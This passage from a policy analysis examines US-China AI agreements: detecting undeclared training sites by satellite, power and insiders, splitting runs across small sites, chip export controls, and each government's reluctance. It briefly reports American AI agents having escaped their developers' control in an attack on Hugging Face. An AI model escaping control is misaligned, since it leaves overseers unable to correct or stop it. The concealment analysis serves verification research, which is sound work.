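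Almost all of that power turns into heat, so the site needs large cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also lists big halls with flat, pale roofs, an electrical substation and rows of backup generators as signs to look for. A similar building surrounded by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack these signs. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use.

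In 2025, Joshua Clymer measured how reliably satellite images reveal data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The 30,000-chip site would be well above 10 megawatts. But this is a single study, and it did not test sites that someone was trying to hide. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many factories and warehouses the method would wrongly flag.

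The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of smaller sites with the H100 arithmetic used earlier.

| H100s | Power (MW) | Signs outside | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 | Large halls, substation, rows of generators | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10–15 | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
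| 100 | 0.1–0.15 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 80 years | 290 days |

A search for runs of 10^26 FLOP can therefore concentrate on sites that satellites have a good chance of finding, but a search for 10^24 FLOP runs would have to include containers.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish undeclared AI data centres from all the others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. By November 2025, Epoch AI had used satellite images, permits and company documents to map sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*. By August 2026 its directory covered 75 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm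 from public sources, so the remaining 85% includes computing power at sites it did not look for. An intelligence agency with better images and more analysts should find more.

Electricity records can narrow the search, since AI chips draw a high, steady load day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. An AI site there could be mistaken for one. Power companies would also have to share their records, and in China the state owns the grid, so the government could withhold those of a secret project. The project could avoid the grid by building its own power station, but that would be visible too. Scher and colleagues add that burying power lines takes a long time and the digging would be visible to satellites.

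### Mines, factories and the seabed

A government that wanted to hide a site would first remove these signs. Teague and colleagues studied the most exotic option, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in sealed containers on the seabed. Seawater would carry away the heat, and in most coastal waters the surface temperature would rise by less than it naturally varies. The electrical transformers would hum at a constant pitch, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect it, usually inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch, which would make the cluster harder to identify.

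Such a cluster would be much easier to notice while workers were building it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the necessary power cables, and most can be tracked by their transponders. Repairs would also be a problem, because common faults in training clusters need someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a state willing to pay heavily for secrecy would try to build one.

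They consider disused mines more practical, because technicians can walk in and construction can look like mining. A data centre inside an ordinary factory would be easier still, because the equipment could arrive in normal deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Unlike the 10-megawatt figure for sites in plain view, this is a judgment, because nobody has measured how well such concealment works.

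### People who know

A country that hides a training site still has to trust the people who work there. The three layers of Baker and colleagues' framework that depend on people need no new technology. It is unclear how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about the site, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others:

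- 500 people: 1 - 0.995^500 = about 92%
- 50 people: 1 - 0.995^50 = about 22%

Smaller sites employ fewer people, so the chance of a leak falls along with the visible signs.

Insiders and spies have a mixed record of exposing secret nuclear programmes. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents then abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence agencies had been watching before Iran declared it. But the agencies had missed much of Iraq's programme before 1991, and in 2002 most US agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, when they were for rockets.

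Fordow is an encouraging precedent, since it was found even though it was underground and a state was hiding it. But nuclear programmes give spies more to look for, because they need unusual materials and equipment, whereas an AI site needs ordinary servers and engineers with ordinary skills.

The two political systems would limit these methods in different ways. Engineers in the United States can talk to journalists or members of Congress, and many change employers, so a private company would find it hard to keep a large run secret. But an engineer who revealed a classified run to Beijing could face prosecution for espionage. In China, engineers have no independent press or courts to turn to, and broad laws on state secrets and espionage would make contact with foreign inspectors dangerous. Engineers would reveal little in interviews if officials were present. An agreement would therefore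 have to make it legal in both countries to report violations to a named body, and let inspectors choose whom to interview. Even then, engineers in China would have good reason to doubt that the legal protection would last.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden training without the other side's permission, but they cannot always use what they find. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty checking intelligence agencies' claims. China would have little reason to accept an American accusation based on a secret source, and other countries would remember that the United States wrongly claimed, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

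### Splitting one run across many sites

A developer could avoid building a large site by dividing the training run among several smaller ones. Chips normally exchange data every time the model's weights are adjusted, which requires very fast connections. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of adjustments before the sites combine their changes. Sending all 810 gigabytes of a model the size of Meta's every ten seconds would need a connection of about 650 gigabits a second. Sending them once an hour would need less than 2 gigabits a second, which an ordinary commercial line can carry.

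The 29,000 chips in the example could then be split across 29 sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw 1 to 1.5 megawatts, within the range where Clymer's classifier missed every data centre. The run may need more computation to reach the same result, because the copies diverge between exchanges. If it needed a third more, the developer would have to hide 39 sites instead of 29.

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. MIRI similarly argues that monitoring only large data centres gives a cheat a reason to split a run across smaller ones. Developers still prefer large sites in normal commercial conditions, so openly distributed runs are a poor guide to what a determined state could do.

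A developer that splits a training run across several sites still needs at least as many chips as it would at one site, and they come from the same few factories. It also needs more people in more places who might talk about the run. Splitting a run therefore weakens satellite detection much more than it weakens a chip register or a whistleblower programme.

### Would anyone notice?

Optimists start from the size of today's training runs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff, with access to data and hardware, could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. That is convincing for known laboratories and data centres, but these inspectors would not be at undeclared sites. The better evidence for optimism is the concentrated chip industry, the tens of megawatts a large run needs, and Clymer's success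 above 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect these advantages to shrink. Efficiency gains, which also undermine a fixed FLOP threshold, reduce the size of the site a developer has to hide, and better chips fit the same computation into a smaller building. If computing needs halved every year, a run that now needs 30 to 45 megawatts would need less than 10 in about two years, even without better chips. Their evidence that computing needs are falling is strong, but they are forecasting how fast those needs will fall for the most dangerous abilities. They also assume that governments could make chip tracking work, and the conflicting counts of China's chips suggest that this would be hard too.

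The two views are partly about different models. The largest training runs have been growing, so a state that wanted to match the leading developers in secret would have to hide more chips. An agreement that covered only the largest runs could raise its reporting threshold as they grow, so the sites to be found would still be ones that satellites can detect. A government worried about a specific ability, such as help with making biological weapons, would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the table shows how quickly the search would then extend to ordinary-looking buildings.

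## Why is Washington reluctant?

In September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Fox News that nobody could check whether China was keeping a promise about AI. Unlike in the Cold War, he argued, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

Sacks was answering calls to slow AI development, and he is largely right that neither government could verify a slowdown today. But a promise only to report the largest training runs could work with weaker checks. Washington and Moscow had little trust in each other in 1972, when they signed SALT I without inspections. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) adds that serious talks require both governments to understand the danger of losing control of AI, but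 not to trust each other. Better verification would not answer the other American objections, above all the fear of giving away a technological lead.

### What the leader has to lose

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He has also warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race (The Business Times, *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*). An official who believes this will judge any disclosure by whether it helps China catch up.

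Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there that the closeness of the AI race complicates any talks on cooperation, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reports that he thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still saw some value in dialogue as a way to build confidence.

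Another argument is that disclosure would hurt the leader more than the follower. If an American declaration showed that a company had moved most of its computation from the main training run to reinforcement learning, a Chinese competitor could copy that decision without repeating the experiments, including the failed ones, that led to it. American developers would less often find something in a Chinese declaration that they had not already tried.

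The size of the American lead depends on the measure. In May Bessent said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". But Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". The gap in private AI investment is far wider, with about 23 times as much in the United States as in China.

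These figures are not conclusive. Arena votes measure which answers people like, not whether a model can hack into a bank or carry out weeks of research, and distillation is well suited to copying the qualities that win votes. The private investment figures leave out Chinese state funding. The Arena result and Hassabis's estimate also predate the models that both countries released from the summer onwards. Together, the figures suggest that in early 2026 the United States led in finished models by a matter of months and had much greater resources.

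With a lead that short, the leader has a lot to gain from knowing how close its rival is. Suppose Washington believes that China is between two and ten months behind, and an American developer wants to hold back a model for four months to fix a safety problem. The United States would still be ahead after the delay if the true gap is ten months, but not if it is two. A reliable notice from Beijing that no comparable training run had started would help Washington decide.

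Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as the Center for American Progress notes. Notices of large training runs would provide evidence for or against that prediction. Even if they proved him right, a government that feared losing its lead would want to know.

How much the leader would give away depends on what it has to declare. The date, site and total FLOP of an American training run would add fairly little to what companies tell their investors and what outsiders can see in satellite images. Splitting the FLOP total between the main run and later reinforcement learning would be more useful to a competitor, but it would also make the figure more informative. Negotiators would have to decide how much of that detail they needed.

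The leader may, however, benefit from sharing evidence of danger. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that "a huge way to influence China is just to honestly show what we're observing". Her example is the attack on Hugging Face. If Chinese officials understood how American AI agents had escaped control, they might watch their own companies more closely, which would make Americans safer too.

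### The president and his officials

On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine reports that he promised to prevent such regulation but admitted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Yet after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he talked about joint safety rules.

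These statements conflict less over a reporting agreement than over most other proposals. Trump objects to global rules and to anything that restrains the technology. An agreement between two governments to notify each other of training runs would not create a global regulator or stop anyone from training. An international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would be much harder to reconcile with the Shenzhen speech, even if it only checked declarations.

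Bessent has made the administration's clearest case for openness. In Associated Press' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), he compares AI to "any cross-border activity" and says that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers is very important. He was explaining the proposed incident alerts, so the remark doesn't commit him to sharing anything about training. But the same reasoning would support each side giving notice of its next model, since a surprise there could also cause alarm.

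The US lead is therefore an argument both for and against a deal. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Sacks fears that a deal would let China win. After Trump announced that China could buy certain chips, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell advanced technology to a country that could reverse engineer it and overtake the United States.

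The split is not simply between departments. The Treasury leads the AI talks, but it also wrote, with the National Security Council, the November rule that tightened China's access to chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes such rules. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If Washington ever wanted to trade access to chips for declarations about training, the Treasury would be involved in both.

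### From selling chips to policing rented ones

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The US government would receive a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. By the May summit the department had approved about ten Chinese companies, each for up to 75,000 chips, according to the Fudan analysis. Together they could have bought about 750,000 chips, enough for about 26 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Later that month Nvidia had still delivered none, and Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases.

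In November policy turned towards tighter control. On the 15th the State Department announced a declaration in which the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA (2026). All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains begun in December 2025.

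The next day the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting advanced chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the H100:

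- 989 x 16 = about 15,800 units per chip
- 12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit for Nvidia's more advanced chips at about 330. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

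Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the department thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from Joe Biden's last weeks in office that was never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this also removed the export category for model weights, so Washington tightened its controls on chips while dropping a planned control on the models they produce.

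### Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

The export controls could give Washington something to bargain with, which is one argument for them, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that they were not on the agenda in the AI talks. Washington has instead used them to bargain over critical minerals. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (Business Times, 2026) describes a tacit understanding in which the United States held off new technology restrictions and China kept supplying the minerals. The November rule put that understanding at risk, and Washington did not publicly offer to soften the rule in return for openness about AI. The Commerce Department could in principle license data centres on condition that their Chinese customers declare large training runs, but Greer's remark suggests that such a trade is some way off.

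A better argument is that controls make chips easier to track. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the authorities presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American-owned recipients in the five newly listed countries need no licence, but the exemption requires monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

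These records would cover quite small amounts of computing. By the earlier arithmetic, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and about 38 days for one of 10^24. The records would also help monitor chips that Chinese users rent abroad. But they mainly show who owns the customers and how much computing power they can use, not whether they trained a model. Only American authorities would see the records, so they would help the US watch China but would not provide mutual disclosure.

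Critics of the controls expect them to push China towards chips that nobody outside China can count. Before the rule, IFP forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rental and another 7% from smuggling. If Washington could enforce its controls perfectly, Chinese developers would have to replace close to 40% of the forecast total or do without it. Shares in SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9% the day after the announcement because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. Domestic chips already made up more than 41% of the Chinese market in 2025.

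The critics are right about the direction but exaggerate how hard the chips are to count. Market researchers already estimate China's output, although their figures conflict, and Beijing could get much better ones from its own factories. A shift to domestic chips would therefore hurt the United States most if it had to track them alone. Under an agreement that opened the factories' records, inspectors could follow a Huawei chip much as they would an Nvidia chip. Huawei also produces far less computing power than Nvidia, so for some years the shift would probably leave China with less capacity for large training runs, hidden or declared.

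The claim that controls remove China's reason to cooperate is harder to test. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, but Xi met Trump two days later and called for closer coordination on AI safety. China had also agreed to the incident channel in September, when older controls were already in force. So the controls have not ended cooperation, but the November rule has barely begun to have an effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the trade truce expires on 10 January.

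### Copied models and suspected spies

Before the May summit, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the distillation of American models. According to the Fudan analysis, the office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and called for government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence. White House officials accused Chinese companies again after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, in July. The administration reportedly considered acting against such Chinese models, but American technology companies objected strongly, and by September it had not acted. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China's position is that a ban on distillation would itself be an unfair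 trading practice.

The distillation accusation makes Americans less willing to share anything, but a notice of a training run would not help anyone distill a model, because it contains none of the model's answers. The more practical problem is that a Chinese declaration could give an accurate FLOP total and still be misleading, since the total does not show whether the model was distilled. Negotiators could ask each side to declare whether a developer had trained on another company's outputs, but any Chinese company that had done so would then have to confirm in writing something that Washington treats as theft.

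Espionage fears may also have influenced the timing of the November rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned that month after the New York Times reported on his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said before he resigned that its board had no reason to believe any secrets had leaked. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, thinks the controversy drove the new rule. It is unlikely to be the only cause, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill with much the same aim in January. Still, any president who proposed to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would have to expect similar suspicions.

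Another worry is that China would not reciprocate when it mattered. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, believes that Beijing takes AI risk seriously. But its handling of COVID-19 suggests that after a major AI incident it would stop communicating rather than explain what had happened. This is a serious objection to relying on the incident channel, but it applies less to routine notices of training runs, which would not require a government to admit a failure.

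### The Senate, Congress and the companies

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so it would need support from both parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed in 1997 with 74 votes, only seven more than it needed, despite the chemical industry's backing. Two years later the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance. An AI treaty with China would face the same doubt. The president could avoid the Senate vote by making the agreement something less than a treaty, as he did with the incident channel, but inspections would probably still require Congress to pass a law.

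Congress has so far found it easier to restrict China's access to chips than to make American companies report to their own government. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would limit foreign adversaries' use of American technology through the cloud. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". Meanwhile, the two bills on reporting AI incidents and dangerous capabilities have stalled.

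Technology companies helped create this climate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces their use of the Chinese threat to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Some of these executives may sincerely fear China, but the argument also served companies that wanted government contracts or lighter regulation. The researcher Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Supporters of a reporting agreement could also invoke China, since the agreement would give Washington a way to find out what China is training.

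Many people who build the models now want something more ambitious than reporting. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It urges the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Anthropic has also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might violate antitrust rules.

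Both companies also want the United States to stay ahead, and both restrict access to their models in China. In May Anthropic warned that loopholes in the chip controls, overseas computing and distillation could let Chinese laboratories narrow the gap to a few months. Wanting both a lead and cooperation is consistent if a longer lead gives developers time to work on safety. But the companies also have a commercial interest in that lead, and their warnings about China give politicians a reason to reject the cooperation they ask for.

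A pacing agreement would have to include some form of reporting, because no government could tell whether developers were slowing down without knowing which training runs they had started. Endorsing the letter did not commit the companies to reporting. OpenAI does not publish how much computation it uses for training, and it might be even less willing to let Washington pass those figures to Beijing.

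## Why is Beijing reluctant?

Chinese officials fear that Washington would use an agreement on AI to hold China back, while American officials fear that one would help China catch up. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could slow its progress. It does not object to inspections in general, however, and has accepted them under several treaties.

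### Where China has accepted inspectors

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997. It declared former weapons facilities, and OPCW inspectors have since visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, credits the convention with helping to keep the peace. The convention also obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War, so China gets a concrete benefit in return for its openness.

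China does not have to accept IAEA inspections, but it has agreed to some oversight that does not expose its weapons programme. Since 1989 it has let the agency choose which facilities to inspect from a list of civilian sites. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though its version mainly covers nuclear trade with states that have no nuclear weapons.

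China has even allowed foreign inspections of its army. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit troops near their shared borders, exchange military data and inspect each other's forces. The limits were balanced, and China had good relations with Moscow.

China was more guarded about the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which it signed in 1996 but has not ratified. The United States has not ratified it either, and the treaty cannot enter into force without both. During the negotiations, China opposed letting governments use their own intelligence to demand an inspection, because American satellites and spies were far better than its own. The final text allows such evidence if a government gathered it lawfully, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast,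 a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

### Refusing to talk about numbers

China has been least willing to discuss its nuclear arsenal with the United States. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited China to join talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would be happy to take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. Even in early 2025, independent estimates gave China about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700.

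American and Chinese officials held arms control consultations in November 2023. China then rejected an American offer of further talks, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry explained that arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). The stated reason had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Beijing refused talks to punish Washington over another dispute, and it could do the same with talks about AI.

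But ten weeks later, China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980 and told the United States beforehand. The Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction. China and Russia have also had an agreement to notify each other of launches since 2009. So Beijing will give warnings that prevent a dangerous mistake even when it refuses to discuss its forces, which makes it more likely to accept the AI incident channel than reports about training.

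### Does the weaker side give up more?

Chinese officials have long argued that openness costs a weaker nuclear power more than a stronger one. A country with few missiles deters an attack partly by keeping its enemy unsure where they all are. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 missiles and its rival can destroy 90% of those it can find:

- if the rival can find half of them: 100 - 45 = 55 survive
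- if the country declares them all: 100 - 90 = 10 survive

A country that declares 2,000 missiles would still have 200 left after an attack that destroyed 90% of them. China has a smaller arsenal and would have fewer left, so it prefers to be open about its intentions, for example by promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but vague about how many weapons it has and where they are.

Weakness is a sound reason for secrecy when an arsenal is small, but it does not fully explain China's behaviour. If it were the only reason, China should have become more open as its arsenal grew. Instead, China stopped sending the IAEA voluntary annual reports on its civilian plutonium after the one for 2016. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that China's white paper on arms control offers only a limited view of why the country is building up its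 forces. A China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists judges in Rust's *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025) that greater openness was never likely. The plutonium reports are an especially bad precedent for an AI agreement that relies on voluntary disclosure, since China was able to stop them without breaking any treaty.

The military side of the argument applies poorly to AI, because a developer can keep copies of a model elsewhere and satellites can find the largest data centres anyway.

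Economic concerns explain Beijing's reluctance much better. A useful declaration would have to state which chips a developer used. Some of a Chinese developer's chips may be smuggled Nvidia chips, and others may be in rented data centres abroad. If Beijing reported either, Washington could find out how the developer got access to the chips and block that access. American developers have much less to fear from declaring their chips, because China does not control their supply.

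Even a declaration about domestic chips would tell Washington something. Suppose a Chinese developer reported a run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 Huawei chips over 100 days:

- 10^26 / (50,000 x 8.64 million seconds) = about 2.3 x 10^14 useful operations a second per chip

That is a little under 60% of the H100 figure used earlier. American officials could work out from one truthful declaration how well Huawei's chips perform in a large cluster, which would help them judge whether the export controls are working.

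American officials argue the opposite, that openness hurts the leader more because the follower can copy its methods. Both arguments can be right, because Beijing has more to lose from describing its hardware, while Washington has more to lose from describing its methods. A notice that gave only a training run's start date and total FLOP would reveal little about hardware or methods, but it would be harder to check.

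Some Chinese companies already publish training details that Beijing might hesitate to declare. In its technical report on V3, a model released in December 2024, DeepSeek disclosed that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for roughly 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek had no illegal source to protect, though, because Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100, for legal sale in China, and it published the figures only after training was over.

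### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

China and the United States have worked together on verification before. From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia exchanged visits with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify a test ban, protect nuclear material and control exports. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

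The exchanges ended after a US House committee led by Christopher Cox published its report in May 1999. The committee accused China of stealing design information on America's most advanced warheads, and treated scientific visits as one way China collected secrets. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the report for factual errors and weak inferences. But US intelligence agencies had separately concluded that China obtained classified weapons information through espionage, though they could not establish how much.

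The same spring, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before the government dropped all but one of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him. Scientists on both sides could see from Lee's case how easily contact with the other country might end a career, even though the case was not about the exchanges.

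An AI engineer who joined a similar project today would face much the same risk. Testing a network tap or power meter means learning how the other side's data centres work, and a hostile politician could later call that spying. Before the first visit, the two governments would need to agree in writing on what the engineers may see and take home.

Some nuclear cooperation did recover. In 2016 the two countries opened a training centre for nuclear security in Beijing, and they later helped convert Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to fuel that is unsuitable for bombs. But this took more than 15 years, and civilian nuclear agencies led it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends that the American national laboratories help organise unofficial talks with China on AI. Camp and Bachman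 wrote the paper at Sandia, so they are proposing a role for their own laboratory. Sandia's experience with monitoring equipment would be useful, but Beijing might be wary because of how the last exchanges ended.

### A maritime agreement that stops in a dispute

In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It had a similar purpose to the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, but it provided for regular meetings about safety rather than setting detailed rules for ships and aircraft.

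In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. For hours after the collision, American officials could not reach a senior Chinese counterpart by phone.

China has repeatedly suspended military contacts to protest against American policy on Taiwan. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime meetings and other defence talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi met in Woodside. Washington has also restricted military contacts in protest, for instance after the 2001 collision.

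Showing anger is not Beijing's only reason for reluctance. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They argue that the United States would fly more surveillance missions near China if it knew that a phone call could settle any accident. The argument is weaker for AI agents that escape their developer's control, because no commander sends them out to test the other side. And if such agents attack, the victim needs a warning more than the country they came from does.

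IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting the maritime agreement's format to AI, with working groups that would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. But the maritime meetings depended on good relations. For an AI version, both sides would need to promise to maintain at least one part, such as a duty to answer warnings, during a political dispute.

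### Safety rules as a tool of containment

Chinese officials see American AI policy as an attempt to preserve a monopoly. When US agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models, China's commerce ministry called the accusation proof of America's "pursuit of technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

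Some Chinese scholars extend the complaint to the language of AI safety. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University describes terms such as "frontier threshold" as tools of industrial policy that protect American companies and make export controls look legitimate. Dong argues that when Anthropic first limited access to its Mythos model, its choice of recipients followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong accepts that the risks are real but finds them hard to separate from US-China competition. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. According to AI Safety in China, she supports exchanges on incident reports and model testing methods, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defined alone.

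American statements give these suspicions some support. In his September essay calling for a slower pace, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead. Requiring them only to report training runs would not preserve that lead, but it would still seem unfair if Washington alone chose the threshold and the tests.

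### Nvidia's summons and the fear of hidden functions

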